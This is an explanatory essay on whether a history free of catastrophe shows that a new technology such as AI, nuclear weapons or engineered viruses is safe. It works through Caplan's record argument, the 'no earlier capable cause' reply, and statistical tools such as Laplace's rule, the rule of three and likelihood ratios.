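# Does being the first technology able to cause a catastrophe explain why that catastrophe has never happened?

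## The skeptic's argument from history and the doomsayer's reply

People often warn that a new technology could cause a disaster on a scale nobody has seen. They have issued such warnings about nuclear weapons, particle colliders, engineered organisms and artificial intelligence (AI). A common answer is that no such disaster has ever happened, so it probably won't happen now. We call this the record argument and the person who makes it the skeptic. The doomsayer, who issued the warning, replies that nothing before this technology could have caused the disaster, so of course it never happened. We call this the first-cause reply. The names "skeptic" and "doomsayer" don't imply that either person is right or wrong.

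### Caplan's million escapes

In August 2006 the economist Bryan Caplan wrote on the economics site Econlib that he was skeptical of all predictions of disaster, including global warming, overpopulation, avian flu and the hyperinflation that some libertarians expected. He admitted that he didn't have time to learn enough about each one to doubt it on its merits. The usual complaint about people who predict disaster is that they compete for attention by telling the scariest story, but he admitted that this was too weak a reason to doubt them all.

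His real argument was that if feared disasters came true more than very rarely, humanity would already be extinct or back in the Stone Age. He thought it "overwhelmingly unlikely" that we had "gotten lucky a million times in a row". He did no arithmetic, but a simple calculation shows why the argument has force. If each of a million occasions had a 1-in-100,000 chance of ending civilization, the chance of surviving them all would be about 1 in 22,000. Anyone who has survived them all should therefore suspect that the danger on each occasion was smaller than 1 in 100,000.

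Caplan restated the argument ten years later in an Econlib post (2016). He named five forces that had worked wonders "so far": industrialization, population growth, computers, nuclear physics and immigration. He granted that anyone can imagine each of them ending badly, for example computers producing a hostile AI or nuclear physics leading to all-out war, but imagining a disaster does not show how probable it is. To estimate that, he proposed starting with the base rate, meaning how often such disasters have happened before, and quoted his 2006 passage. He would then ask how long the force had operated without disaster, since "centuries of success deserve heavy weight". Finally, he would ask how long people had been predicting doom from it, because a long history of alarm suggests that people are prone to paranoia on that subject.

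A reader called Koenfucius replied in the comments on 25 March 2016, sharing Caplan's optimism but doubting the base rate. Koenfucius argued that as recently as perhaps ten generations ago, people did not have the technology to wipe out humanity or throw it back to the Stone Age. Of the million lucky escapes, Koenfucius concluded, "the first 999,995 times there was no luck involved".

That leaves five rather than a million. Both numbers are rhetorical, but the difference matters a great deal to the inference. If each of five occasions had a one-in-ten chance of ending civilization, the chance of surviving them all would still be 59 percent, so five escapes are unremarkable even when the danger is severe. A doomsayer discussing a technology that has only just arrived can go further than Koenfucius did and say that there have been no relevant escapes. Another reader, David Condon, pointed out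 on the same page that two of Caplan's five forces, computers and nuclear technology, date only from the twentieth century, so nobody has centuries of success with them to consider.

In 2006, Caplan anticipated a looser form of the objection ("That was then, this is now") and answered that people could have said the same at every earlier upheaval and would have been wrong each time. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), who writes on the dangers of AI, conceded that things had gone well so far but held that a forecast based on known causes can override a "surface generalization".

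### The terms, and a gas boiler

Suppose a family has heated its house with electricity for thirty years without a case of carbon monoxide poisoning, and this winter it installs a gas boiler. The clean record doesn't show that the boiler is safe, because electric heating doesn't produce carbon monoxide.

The boiler is *capable* of poisoning the family, meaning it could do so under conditions that could really arise, such as a blocked flue, even if that is unlikely. The electric heaters were not capable of it, because they burn nothing. *Exposure* is the number of years, events or technologies in which the bad outcome could have happened, so the family's thirty years in the house count as zero exposure.

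The family's *prior* is the probability it gives to a dangerous fault before it counts the clean record. From what it knows about boilers and installers, it might settle on 1 in 100. The *likelihood ratio* measures what the record adds. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Thirty years without poisoning were equally certain whether the new boiler is faulty or sound, so the ratio is 1. The evidence favours neither hypothesis, and the family should stay at 1 in 100.

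Now suppose that the same boiler had been running for all thirty years, and that a faulty one has a one-in-ten chance of poisoning somebody in any given year. A faulty boiler would get through thirty years harmlessly about 4 percent of the time, and a sound one always would. The likelihood ratio is about 0.04, and the probability of a fault drops from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 2,300. In both versions the family looks back on thirty years without an accident. Only the exposure differs. (A wood stove in the electric house would complicate matters, since a stove also gives off carbon monoxide, and the family might then have learned something about how well the house airs itself.)

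### Both arguments as premises

In these terms the record argument runs as follows.

1. In the past there were very many occasions on which a catastrophe of this kind could have happened.
2. It happened on none of them.
3. If the chance on each occasion had been more than tiny, so long a run of escapes would have been very improbable.
4. So the chance on each occasion was probably tiny.
5. The present occasion is like the earlier ones.
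6. So the chance now is probably tiny.

The first-cause reply has a different shape.

1. A catastrophe of this kind can happen only where a capable cause exists.
2. Before the new technology, no capable cause existed.
3. So the catastrophe would have been absent from the past whether the new technology is dangerous or safe.
4. Evidence that is equally probable on two hypotheses favours neither.
5. So the absence of the catastrophe before the new technology is no evidence about how dangerous that technology is.

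A doomsayer who argues this way can accept that the catastrophe never happened and that long runs of luck are improbable. The two sides disagree about whether the present resembles the past and about how many times the catastrophe could have happened, which the skeptic puts at a great many and the doomsayer at none. The doomsayer does not conclude that the technology is dangerous, and the argument leaves both sides to rely on their priors.

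Factually, the doomsayer's reply depends almost entirely on the claim that no capable cause existed before. The claim has some support for means of deliberate destruction. *Extinction of the human species*, a Cambridge article on what could end humanity, attributes weapons such as nuclear bombs to the science and technology of the last century. But the claim is false for causes in general, because a large enough asteroid could have ended humanity in any century. Another commenter under Caplan's post noted that impacts and massive eruptions, rare or absent in written history, are fairly frequent on geological timescales. So "no luck involved" is a little too strong, but luck with asteroids is evidence about the risk from asteroids, and it would be odd to treat it as reassurance about bombs.

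The dispute is partly about the *reference class*, the set of past cases used to calculate a frequency. Caplan includes every feared disaster and every social upheaval, while the doomsayer includes only cases in which something could have caused the catastrophe, and there may be no such cases.

### Two records that skeptics run together

Caplan shifts between two bodies of evidence, the record of catastrophes that did not happen and the record of failed predictions of catastrophe. He starts from humanity's survival and ends with a rule about forecasts, that disasters are "milder than predicted".

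*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay by Ben Landau-Taylor in Palladium, gives a long account of the failed predictions. It starts with the fear between the world wars that aerial bombing would end civilization, which Stanley Baldwin and Clement Attlee both voiced in the British parliament. It goes on to radioactive "cobalt bombs", nuclear winter, the mass starvation that Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted for the 1970s, the exhaustion of raw materials, a planet too hot to live on, and now AI. According to Landau-Taylor, the public loses interest in an apocalypse that hasn't arrived after twenty or thirty years. A broader version of the argument includes milder fears, such as the worry that coffee shops would destroy the social order. The blogger algon33 sets out this version in *the doomers were right* in order to dispute it.

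Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear of technological apocalypse before the end of the First World War, so the record of failed predictions is about a century old and contains at most some dozens of cases. The record of human survival is much longer, going back as far as humanity does. We can use the survival record to judge hazards and the record of failed predictions to judge forecasters. The first-cause reply applies only to the survival record. Ehrlich claimed that a capable cause already existed in 1968, so when the 1970s passed without the collapse he expected, that counted against his forecast, even if earlier centuries had no such cause.

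Past forecasts of doom are hard to score. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that the prophets of overpopulation and global cooling never said that everyone would die, so their failures are weak evidence for the principle that the world never ends. He adds that some prophecies of mass death came true, and gives the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as examples. He does not say who had prophesied them, but Landau-Taylor's own material includes forecasts of the war. Baldwin expected it to wipe out European civilization, chiefly from the air. Cities were bombed, but European civilization survived, so he was right to expect a disaster but overestimated its size. A forecast of extinction can only ever be recorded as a failure, because nobody would be left to record that it had come true.

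Landau-Taylor draws a more cautious conclusion than Caplan. He grants that people should judge each prediction's reasoning apart from the trend, and that technology's power to destroy increases over time. The second concession supplies much of what the doomsayer needs for the first-cause reply.

### Why a catastrophe might be missing from the past

Forecasts aside, there are three possible explanations for why the catastrophe has not occurred. The hazard may be small, with capable causes having existed for a long time but very seldom doing harm. There may have been no capable cause. Or the hazard may have been large and humanity lucky. This last explanation relies on *survivorship*, the fact that observers can only find themselves in histories that left observers alive.

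Koenfucius conflated two of these arguments. The comment says that no luck was involved, but then suggests that millions of other planets may have met a terrible fate without our knowing, and compares Caplan to a trader who beats the market for twenty quarters in a row and credits his own skill. The comparison illustrates survivorship well, because if a million traders each tossed a coin twenty times, about one would get all heads. But that trader was lucky, and the point about our ancestors was that they needed no luck. A doomsayer can say that humanity needed no luck before 1945 and a good deal of it afterwards, but can't consistently say both about the same danger in the same years.

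It matters in practice which explanation is right. If the hazard was small, the skeptic's reassurance holds for as long as conditions stay similar. If no capable cause existed, the past is no reason for either comfort or alarm about the new technology. If the explanation is survivorship, the record can't show that even the past was safe, because survivors would see no catastrophe in their history even if it had been extremely dangerous. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom treat this selection bias as a loophole that any argument from survival has to close. The bias applies only to disasters that leave few or no observers, so it would not hide a plague that killed half of humanity, since billions of people would be left to record it.

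### How bad is a catastrophe?

"Catastrophe" can mean anything from mass death to extinction, and estimates of its probability depend heavily on which is meant. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record on short-range questions, gave 9 percent for catastrophe and 1 percent for extinction.

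Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from two other permanent outcomes, the collapse of civilization and the loss of human influence over the future. They insist that extinction needs its own argument. People live across the globe in very different circumstances, so anyone who predicts that all of them will die has to explain why nobody anywhere would be rescued, adapt or simply survive.

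Caplan's threshold for catastrophe varies. In 2006 his evidence was that humanity had not gone extinct or returned to the Stone Age, yet he used it to argue that global warming would be milder than the models predict. A species can survive any number of famines, wars and ruinous changes of climate. His bets use a stricter threshold. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying Greg Colburn $250, in return for which Colburn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The terms match those of a bet he made with Yudkowsky in 2017. The world counts as not ended if biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth, so Caplan would win even if a war had killed seven billion people.

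The history of mass death contradicts both the skeptic's claim that such a thing has never happened and the doomsayer's claim that nothing before modern weapons could cause it. By Landau-Taylor's figures, the Second World War killed about seven percent of Europe's population, and so did the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. Only the more severe catastrophes, the worldwide collapse of civilization and human extinction, have never happened, so a doomsayer can claim only for these that a technology is the first able to cause them. The claim still has to be true of that technology and that level of harm, and a skeptic may fairly ask how anyone knows. That leaves the question of when the first-cause reply adequately answers the record.

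## How much an unbroken record can prove

Since the eighteenth century, statisticians have studied how to estimate the probability of an event that has had many opportunities to happen and never has. This is the problem behind Caplan's million escapes. The statisticians' methods put the record argument in its strongest form, but they require a count of the opportunities, and people who agree on every historical fact can disagree about that count by a factor of millions.

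### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) recount his answer in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*. He dated the start of history to 5,000 years before his time, counted 1,826,213 days since then, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 on another sunrise.

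Laplace's method works for catastrophes too. Suppose that a catastrophe has the same unknown chance, p, of happening in each trial, and that the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. A trial can be a year, an invention or anything else that gives the catastrophe an opportunity to happen. Laplace's prior for p was uniform, meaning he treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

The chance of getting through k trials safely is (1 − p)^k, and the average of that quantity over all values of p is 1/(k + 1). So at the outset, the chance of getting through n trials is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of getting through n + m trials is 1/(n + m + 1). A person who has already survived n trials and faces m more should divide 1/(n + m + 1) by 1/(n + 1), which gives a survival probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The probability of at least one catastrophe in the next m trials is the remainder:

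m / (n + m + 1)

For a single further trial, this comes to 1/(n + 2). If Caplan can really count a million escapes, the chance of disaster on the next trial is about one in a million. If he can count only the five that Koenfucius allowed him, it is one in seven. With no escapes, the formula gives one half, the average of the prior.

An unbroken record is also less reassuring over longer forecasts. By this formula, a civilization that has gone 1,000 years without a catastrophe has roughly an even chance of one in the next 1,000. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, apply the rule to natural extinction. They reason that nature has changed little in 10,000 years and has not wiped out humanity in that time, so the chance that it will do so in the next century is at most around 1 percent (100 divided by 10,101). They call this a naive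 use of the rule and use the figure only as an upper limit, to support their view that if humanity does die out this century, people will almost certainly have caused it.

### The rule of three

A second method needs no prior. It finds the largest p for which an unbroken record would not be surprising. If "surprising" means having a probability below 5 percent, this is the p that makes (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3. After n trials without an event, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance per trial is therefore roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

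Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule for doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients with no deaths or no complications.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell an example from the 1983 article. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8 percent, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The clean record is weak evidence that the new agent is safer, because the old agent would also cause no serious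 reactions in 167 patients 78 percent of the time. Bringing the bound down to the old agent's rate would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

An upper bound of this kind can be much higher than the best estimate of the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, describes 3/n as a worst case and proposes 2/(5n) as a best guess. In one of its examples, an audit finds that 1 in 100 sepsis deaths was avoidable. A hospital then changes its procedures and sees no preventable deaths among 50 patients. By the rule of three, the risk could now be as high as 6 percent, six times the old figure, but the best guess from the same 50 patients is 0.8 percent, slightly below the old 1 percent.

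Mistaking an upper bound for a best estimate can do harm. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To find the chance that she was ill, her father and his colleagues needed the rate of false positives, but the programme had never had one. The rule of three gave a rate of 3 in 13,000, which looked cautious but implied only a 1.8 percent chance that she had the disorder. Their best estimate of the rate, about 1 in 14,000, raised that chance to 5.3 percent. A rate of zero would have made the diagnosis certain. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should be "candid" rather than "conservative" and report the whole range of what they believe. Quoting 3/n as the risk of catastrophe is much the same mistake as quoting zero.

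### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Humans have survived for about 200,000 years. By the rule of three, the chance of natural extinction is probably below 3 in 200,000 a year, which is about 1 in 67,000 a year or 0.15 percent a century.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) made a closely related calculation in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assumed a constant yearly rate of extinction, μ, which makes the chance of surviving t years e^(−μt), and then ruled out rates that would have made surviving this long too improbable. With a cutoff probability of 1 in 10, the upper bound was 1 in 87,000 a year. With a cutoff of one in a million, it was 1 in 14,000 a year, and they consider a higher natural risk almost out of the question. The rule of three uses a cutoff of 1 in 20, so its bound falls between these two.

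The argument from the record is strongest for natural hazards. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threatened our ancestors throughout the past 200,000 years, so nearly all of that time counts as exposure. The calculation also covers natural hazards nobody has identified, because they too could have killed everyone during that time. Independent evidence fits the result. The highest fossil-based estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well below the bound, and asteroids more than five kilometres wide strike only about once in six million years.

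Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether survivorship could have inflated the record, since only a species that lasted long enough to develop science could do the calculation. In the simplest version of the test, correcting for this loosened the bounds by less than a factor of two. If extinction were very likely in any given millennium, most species that reached science would have done so unusually fast and would look back on a short history, so humanity's long history is still evidence against such a high risk. The correction became severe only if developing science takes a nearly fixed time, close to the whole 200,000 years, with almost no chance of an early start. They find that implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere.

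The bound holds only for risks that have stayed constant or declined, so it can't exclude a much higher risk from nuclear weapons or man-made climate change. It still has some use for old hazards in new conditions. Anyone who claims that natural disease now has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must also hold that modern life has multiplied the ancient risk at least fourteenfold. That could be true, given air travel and large cities, but it needs support. *Extinction of the human species* reports a related caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the estimate leaves out how ancient threats would interact with the weak points of modern civilization.

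### Drawing inventions from an urn

Most doomsayers worry about inventions rather than asteroids. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls blindly from an urn. A white ball is a fairly harmless technology, and a black ball is one that devastates the civilization that discovers it. Humanity has drawn many balls, and so far none has been black.

A post on an online forum combines this picture with Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of drawing a black ball, meaning extinction, in the next century. Its author warns that the model may be too simple to be useful. The calculation requires a number of past draws, n, and a number of future draws, m. Nobody knows how to count inventions, so the author tried several substitutes.

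| What counts as one draw | Draws so far (n) | Draws in the next century (m) | Approximate chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year since 1750 | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 6.2 × 10^11 | 10^12 | 62% |
| $1 billion of economic output since 1750 | 3.94 × 10^6 | 3.76 × 10^7 | 90% |

The post's text gives about 10 × 10^12 person-years for the coming century, but its calculation uses 10^12, which yields 62 percent. The larger figure would yield 94 percent. The smaller figure is almost certainly right, because ten billion people living for a hundred years make 10^12 person-years.

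When the numbers are large, the 1 in the formula hardly matters, and the result is close to m/(n + m), the next century's share of all exposure, past and future. The answers differ so much because that share depends on how exposure is measured. A century is a small part of the time since farming began. But measuring exposure by a quantity that grows, such as economic output, gives the future more weight relative to the past. On the post's figures, the economy will produce more than nine times as much in the next hundred years as it has since 1750.

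Dividing a given quantity into smaller units hardly changes the answer. Counting days since 1750 instead of years moves it from 28.5 to 28.6 percent. The post's author expected the result not to depend much on how one divides up time or resources. That is true of the size of the units, but the choice of which quantity to divide can move the answer from 1 percent to 90, as seen in the table.

The right unit depends on what produces black balls. If they turn up at a steady rate per calendar year, the skeptic should count years. If they come from research, person-years or output may be closer, and researchers' working hours might be better than either. The record can't settle this, because with no catastrophes the observed rate is zero in every unit. If there had been ten, their timing would have helped. Even spacing would favour counting years, and a concentration in recent decades would favour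 counting output.

The 1 percent in the top row equals the figure Critch and Krueger obtained for natural extinction, although the urn concerns technology. The formula uses only counts of trials, so it gives the same answer for asteroids as for engineered viruses. The model supports only its author's modest conclusion that, if most technological development still lies ahead, the harmlessness of past inventions can't justify much confidence about future ones.

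### The reference class problem

Choosing a unit is an instance of what philosophers and statisticians call the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and the frequency of disaster differs from one class to another. The frequencies don't determine which class to use.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues get their bound of 1 in 87,000 a year from the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived. Applied to the whole genus *Homo*, which originated about two million years ago, the same method gives 1 in 870,000. The bound is ten times lower only because it counts *Homo erectus* and other early humans as part of "us". But a skeptic who counts these relatives also has to count their extinctions. The genus has survived, but *Homo erectus*, *Homo habilis* and the Neanderthals all died out. The median span of a hominin species in the fossil record is about 620,000 years, or 970,000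 after a correction for gaps, which works out at a risk of roughly one in a million a year. That risk is still low, but the estimate comes from counting extinctions rather than from their absence.

New technologies are harder to classify. A virus engineered to spread more easily belongs to the class of all viruses, none of which has ended humanity in 200,000 years, but also to the class of all inventions and the much smaller class of viruses altered to be more contagious. The large classes have long records, but most of their members have little in common with the new virus. The members of the small class are much more like it, but there are too few of them to prove much. Even if twenty such viruses had already escaped without causing a catastrophe, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per escape would still be about 14 percent. Nuclear war raises the same problem, because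 its record could start with the first wars or in 1949, when a second country tested a bomb.

Skeptics and doomsayers both have to say which features of a technology affect the danger and why. A skeptic who chooses the largest class of technologies available assumes that the new one is as safe as the average member, which is what the doomsayer denies. A doomsayer also proves nothing by narrowing the class until the new technology is its only member, because everything is unique when described in enough detail.

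### Objections to Laplace's prior

Even with an agreed count, Laplace's rule depends on his uniform prior, which statisticians have criticized for several reasons. Winkler and colleagues point out that it places half of the probability on values of p above one half. Nobody believes that about the risk from a contrast agent, and it would be even stranger to believe it about the yearly chance of extinction.

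Someone who knows nothing about a rate need not start from a uniform prior. Harold Jeffreys, a twentieth-century British statistician, recommended a prior that puts more weight near 0 and 1, and after a long clean record it roughly halves Laplace's estimate for the next trial. With this prior, the four answers in the urn table become about 0.5, 15, 38 and 69 percent. Martin and colleagues ask why two priors that are both meant to express ignorance should give different answers from the same data. The choice of prior can matter a great deal when no events are on record, though it would matter little if there were many. For the 167 patients, Winkler and colleagues found that supposedly neutral priors gave upper bounds from nearly zero to 1.8 percent. They preferred to start from what radiologists already knew, and with a prior centred on the old agent's rate, their upper bound for the new one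 was 0.11 percent.

The skeptic can also object to the uniform prior. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, explains that under this prior the probability that the sun will rise forever is exactly zero and stays zero after any number of sunrises. Similarly, the prior gives zero probability to a catastrophe being impossible. The formula m/(n + m + 1) therefore approaches 1 as m grows, whatever the subject, so it would predict an eventual catastrophe even from a technology that can't cause one, such as the toaster.

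Jeffreys also proposed a remedy for this, which was to put half of the prior on the hypothesis that the regularity never fails and spread the other half evenly, as Laplace had done. After n trials without an exception, the probability that none will ever occur is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). For the urn with 250 yearly draws, the probability that it contains no black balls rises to 99.6 percent, and the chance of drawing one in the next century falls from 28 percent to about 0.1 percent.

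This result depends heavily on how the record is divided into draws, which made no difference before. If the draws since 1750 are days instead of years, the chance for the next century drops again, to about 3 in a million, although nobody has learned anything new. This happens because a uniform prior on the daily chance implies that a dangerous urn would probably produce a black ball within days, so a single quiet week already counts heavily in favour of a safe one. Costa objects instead that the share Jeffreys reserved for the exceptionless law is arbitrary and can't come from the data. A pessimist could reserve one percent instead of half and claim to be just as neutral.

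Martin and colleagues recently proposed a method that uses no prior. For each possible value of p, they calculate the probability of a result that fits that value as badly as the actual record does, or worse. If this probability is very low, they count that value as barely possible. After ten trials without an event, chances of up to about 27 percent per trial remain possible at the 95 percent level. They also derive a single estimate, which generally lies between Laplace's and Jeffreys's for records of up to 30 trials. Laplace's and Jeffreys's estimates of the chance of an event on the next trial never differ by more than a factor of two, so using the new method changes the answer far less than changing the unit did in the urn example.

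Martin and colleagues state that their model, like Laplace's, still needs comparable trials, because it does not allow the experiment to change from one trial to the next. Laplace cautioned that his odds of a sunrise would be far higher for someone who understood what governs the days and seasons and saw that nothing could interrupt it. Knowing the cause can also lower the odds, as it would for an astronomer who saw something coming that would stop the Earth turning. The doomsayer claims to have this second kind of knowledge.

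## Why the record says nothing if no earlier cause was capable

A doomsayer who says that nothing before the new technology could have caused the catastrophe is making a claim about causes. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in, shows what that claim does to the skeptic's argument. The theorem is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival:

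odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 should leave everyone's opinion where it was.

### A hundred matches

Suppose a man has struck a hundred matches in his shed over the years without causing an explosion. Yesterday somebody delivered an unlabelled gas cylinder, which holds either propane, which burns, or nitrogen, which doesn't. The matches can't help him decide which. There was no gas in the shed when he struck them, so a hundred harmless matches were certain if the cylinder holds propane and equally certain if it holds nitrogen. If he thought the two gases equally likely before he remembered the matches, he should still think so afterwards. (One more match, with the valve open, would be very informative.)

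The calculation for technologies has the same form. One hypothesis is that capable technologies are dangerous, meaning fairly likely to cause the catastrophe. The other is that they are safe, meaning very unlikely to cause it. If no past technology was capable, a record without the catastrophe has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The length of the record makes no difference, because multiplying 1 by itself always gives 1. The rule of three doesn't help the skeptic either, because it divides 3 by the number of opportunities, which is zero.

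The reply only requires that a quiet past was equally probable on both hypotheses, even if it wasn't certain. If an asteroid had a 10 percent chance of ending humanity over the whole period, a quiet past had a probability of 0.9 on both hypotheses, and 0.9 divided by 0.9 is also 1.

### Caplan's rule about missing evidence

Caplan had endorsed the principle behind the reply nine years before Koenfucius used it on him. In a post on Econlib (2007), he praised Yudkowsky for attacking the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Yudkowsky's rule is that if making an observation would raise the probability of a hypothesis, failing to make it must lower that probability. This follows because the probability a person holds now is a weighted average of the two that he might hold after looking:

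P(H) = P(E) × P(H if E) + P(not E) × P(H if not E)

Here P stands for probability, H for the hypothesis and E for the observation.

A skeptic can use this rule to argue that the lack of a past catastrophe must be evidence that capable technologies are safe, since a catastrophe would have been strong evidence that they are dangerous. Under the same formula, that evidence for safety is weaker if a catastrophe was less likely. Suppose somebody gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of 50 percent and would raise that to 99 percent on learning of a past catastrophe. If a past catastrophe had a 9 percent chance of occurring, its absence lowers the probability to about 45 percent. If it had a 1 percent chance, its absence lowers the probability only to 49.5 percent. If it had no chance at all, the first term of the formula is zero, and the probability stays at 50 percent.

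Yudkowsky made the same qualification in the passage that Caplan quoted. He wrote that a missing observation can be strong or very weak evidence of absence, "depending on how likely the cause is to produce ...". Caplan's own example was Santa Claus. Nobody has found his workshop at the North Pole, which is a fair argument against Santa, but failing to find it in Ohio would not be. A commenter called Caliban Darklock gave a better example, the coelacanth, a fish that people believed extinct until somebody caught one. They had been looking where coelacanths used to live, and the living ones were elsewhere.

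### Eddington's net

The philosopher Elliott Sober discusses a more exact version of this problem, taken from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone fishes in a lake with a net, and every fish in the catch is more than ten inches long. One hypothesis is that all the fish in the lake are that long, and another is that only half of them are. With a fine net and a random catch of twenty, this result would be certain on the first hypothesis and have a probability of about one in a million on the second. But if the holes in the net are ten inches wide, it can't hold a shorter fish, so any catch would contain only long fish on both hypotheses and would favour neither.

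Sober assumes that the net will fill up whichever hypothesis is true. Without that assumption, the number of fish might be informative even though their length is not, because a lake with fewer long fish might fill the net more slowly. The first-cause reply is similarly limited, because it removes only the absence of the catastrophe as evidence. Other facts about the past may still be relevant.

Applying Bostrom's urn to a new kind of technology raises the same problem as the fisherman's net. The urn calculation treats past inventions as a random sample of all the inventions there will ever be. But according to the doomsayer, earlier science was like a net with wide holes, and could bring up only technologies that couldn't cause the catastrophe. A long run of harmless inventions would then have been guaranteed, however many dangerous ones remained to be found. Adding more past inventions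 to the sample wouldn't correct this, just as the fisherman can't learn about short fish by casting the same net again.

### Screening off and explaining away

Philosophers say that one fact *screens off* a second from a third if, given the first, the second makes no difference to the probability of the third. During a power cut, for example, a lamp is dark whether its switch is on or off. The power cut screens off the switch from the lamp, so nobody can tell from the dark lamp which position the switch is in. When the power is on, a dark lamp is good evidence that the switch is off.

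In the first-cause reply, the lack of any capable technology corresponds to the power cut, the danger of capable technologies to the switch, and the catastrophe's absence from the past to the dark lamp. If no past technology was capable of causing the catastrophe, it would not have happened whether capable technologies are dangerous or safe. If some past technologies *were* capable, its absence is evidence that capable technologies are safe.

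*Explaining away* is a different idea, though people often mention the two together. It comes from work on probabilistic networks, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. *Explaining 'explaining away'* (Wellman and Henrion, 1993) describes it as a pattern of reasoning in which confirming one cause of an event reduces the need to suppose another. A wet pavement suggests rain, but a passer-by who learns that a sprinkler was running has less reason to believe that it rained.

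The catastrophe may never have happened because capable technologies are safe, or because no past technology was capable. Suppose a skeptic starts at 50 percent on safety and thinks it equally likely that all of 100 past technologies were capable or that none was. A capable technology has a 0.2 chance of causing the catastrophe if such technologies are dangerous and a 0.001 chance if they are safe. Once she learns that no catastrophe occurred, she should raise her probability of safety to about 66 percent. If the doomsayer then convinces her that none of the 100 was capable, she should return to 50 percent, because they would not have caused the catastrophe whether capable technologies are safe or dangerous.

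Wellman and Henrion point out that confirming one cause can also make another more probable. After an explosion that might have been a bomb, learning that somebody had struck a match makes a gas leak more likely, because a match and a leak can produce an explosion together but neither can do so alone. Whether confirming one cause raises or lowers the probability of another depends on a property of their interaction that Wellman and Henrion call product synergy. Confirming one of the skeptic's two explanations lowers the probability of the other, because either is enough by itself to make a quiet past likely. If neither were true, 100 harmless technologies would have a probability of about 2 in 10 billion.

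The reply is better described as screening off than as explaining away. Screening off gives the exact result, a likelihood ratio of 1, and applies equally to people who never found the record comforting. Explaining away describes what happens when a skeptic who did find it comforting accepts the doomsayer's claim about the past.

### When some past technologies may have been capable

Hardly anyone can be certain that no past invention could have caused the catastrophe. Suppose again that there have been 100 past technologies, but that each independently had a chance c of being capable of causing it. As before, a capable technology has a 0.2 chance of causing the catastrophe under one hypothesis and a 0.001 chance under the other.

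A past technology could have caused the catastrophe only by being capable and then doing the harm. On the dangerous hypothesis the chance of both is 0.2c, so the chance that it did no such harm is 1 − 0.2c, and the chance that all 100 did none is (1 − 0.2c)^100. On the safe hypothesis, the same steps give (1 − 0.001c)^100. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second:

((1 − 0.2c) / (1 − 0.001c))^100

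The table shows how a past without the catastrophe changes the probability of the dangerous hypothesis for different values of c, starting from priors of 50 percent and 1 percent.

| Chance that each technology was capable (c) | Expected number capable | Likelihood ratio | From a prior of 50% | From a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.82 | 45% | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.37 | 27% | 0.4% |
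| 0.1 | 10 | 0.13 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 100 | 2 × 10^-10 | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in a trillion |

The first-cause reply therefore weakens quickly as c rises. It keeps most of its force if the doomsayer is 99 percent sure that each past technology was incapable, but loses most of it if the doomsayer is only 90 percent sure. At 90 percent, c is 0.1, so about ten of the 100 technologies were probably capable. If each of those had a 0.2 chance of causing a catastrophe, all ten would turn out harmless only about 11 percent of the time. To keep the dangerous hypothesis at 49 percent, the doomsayer would have to be 99.8 percent sure that each technology was incapable.

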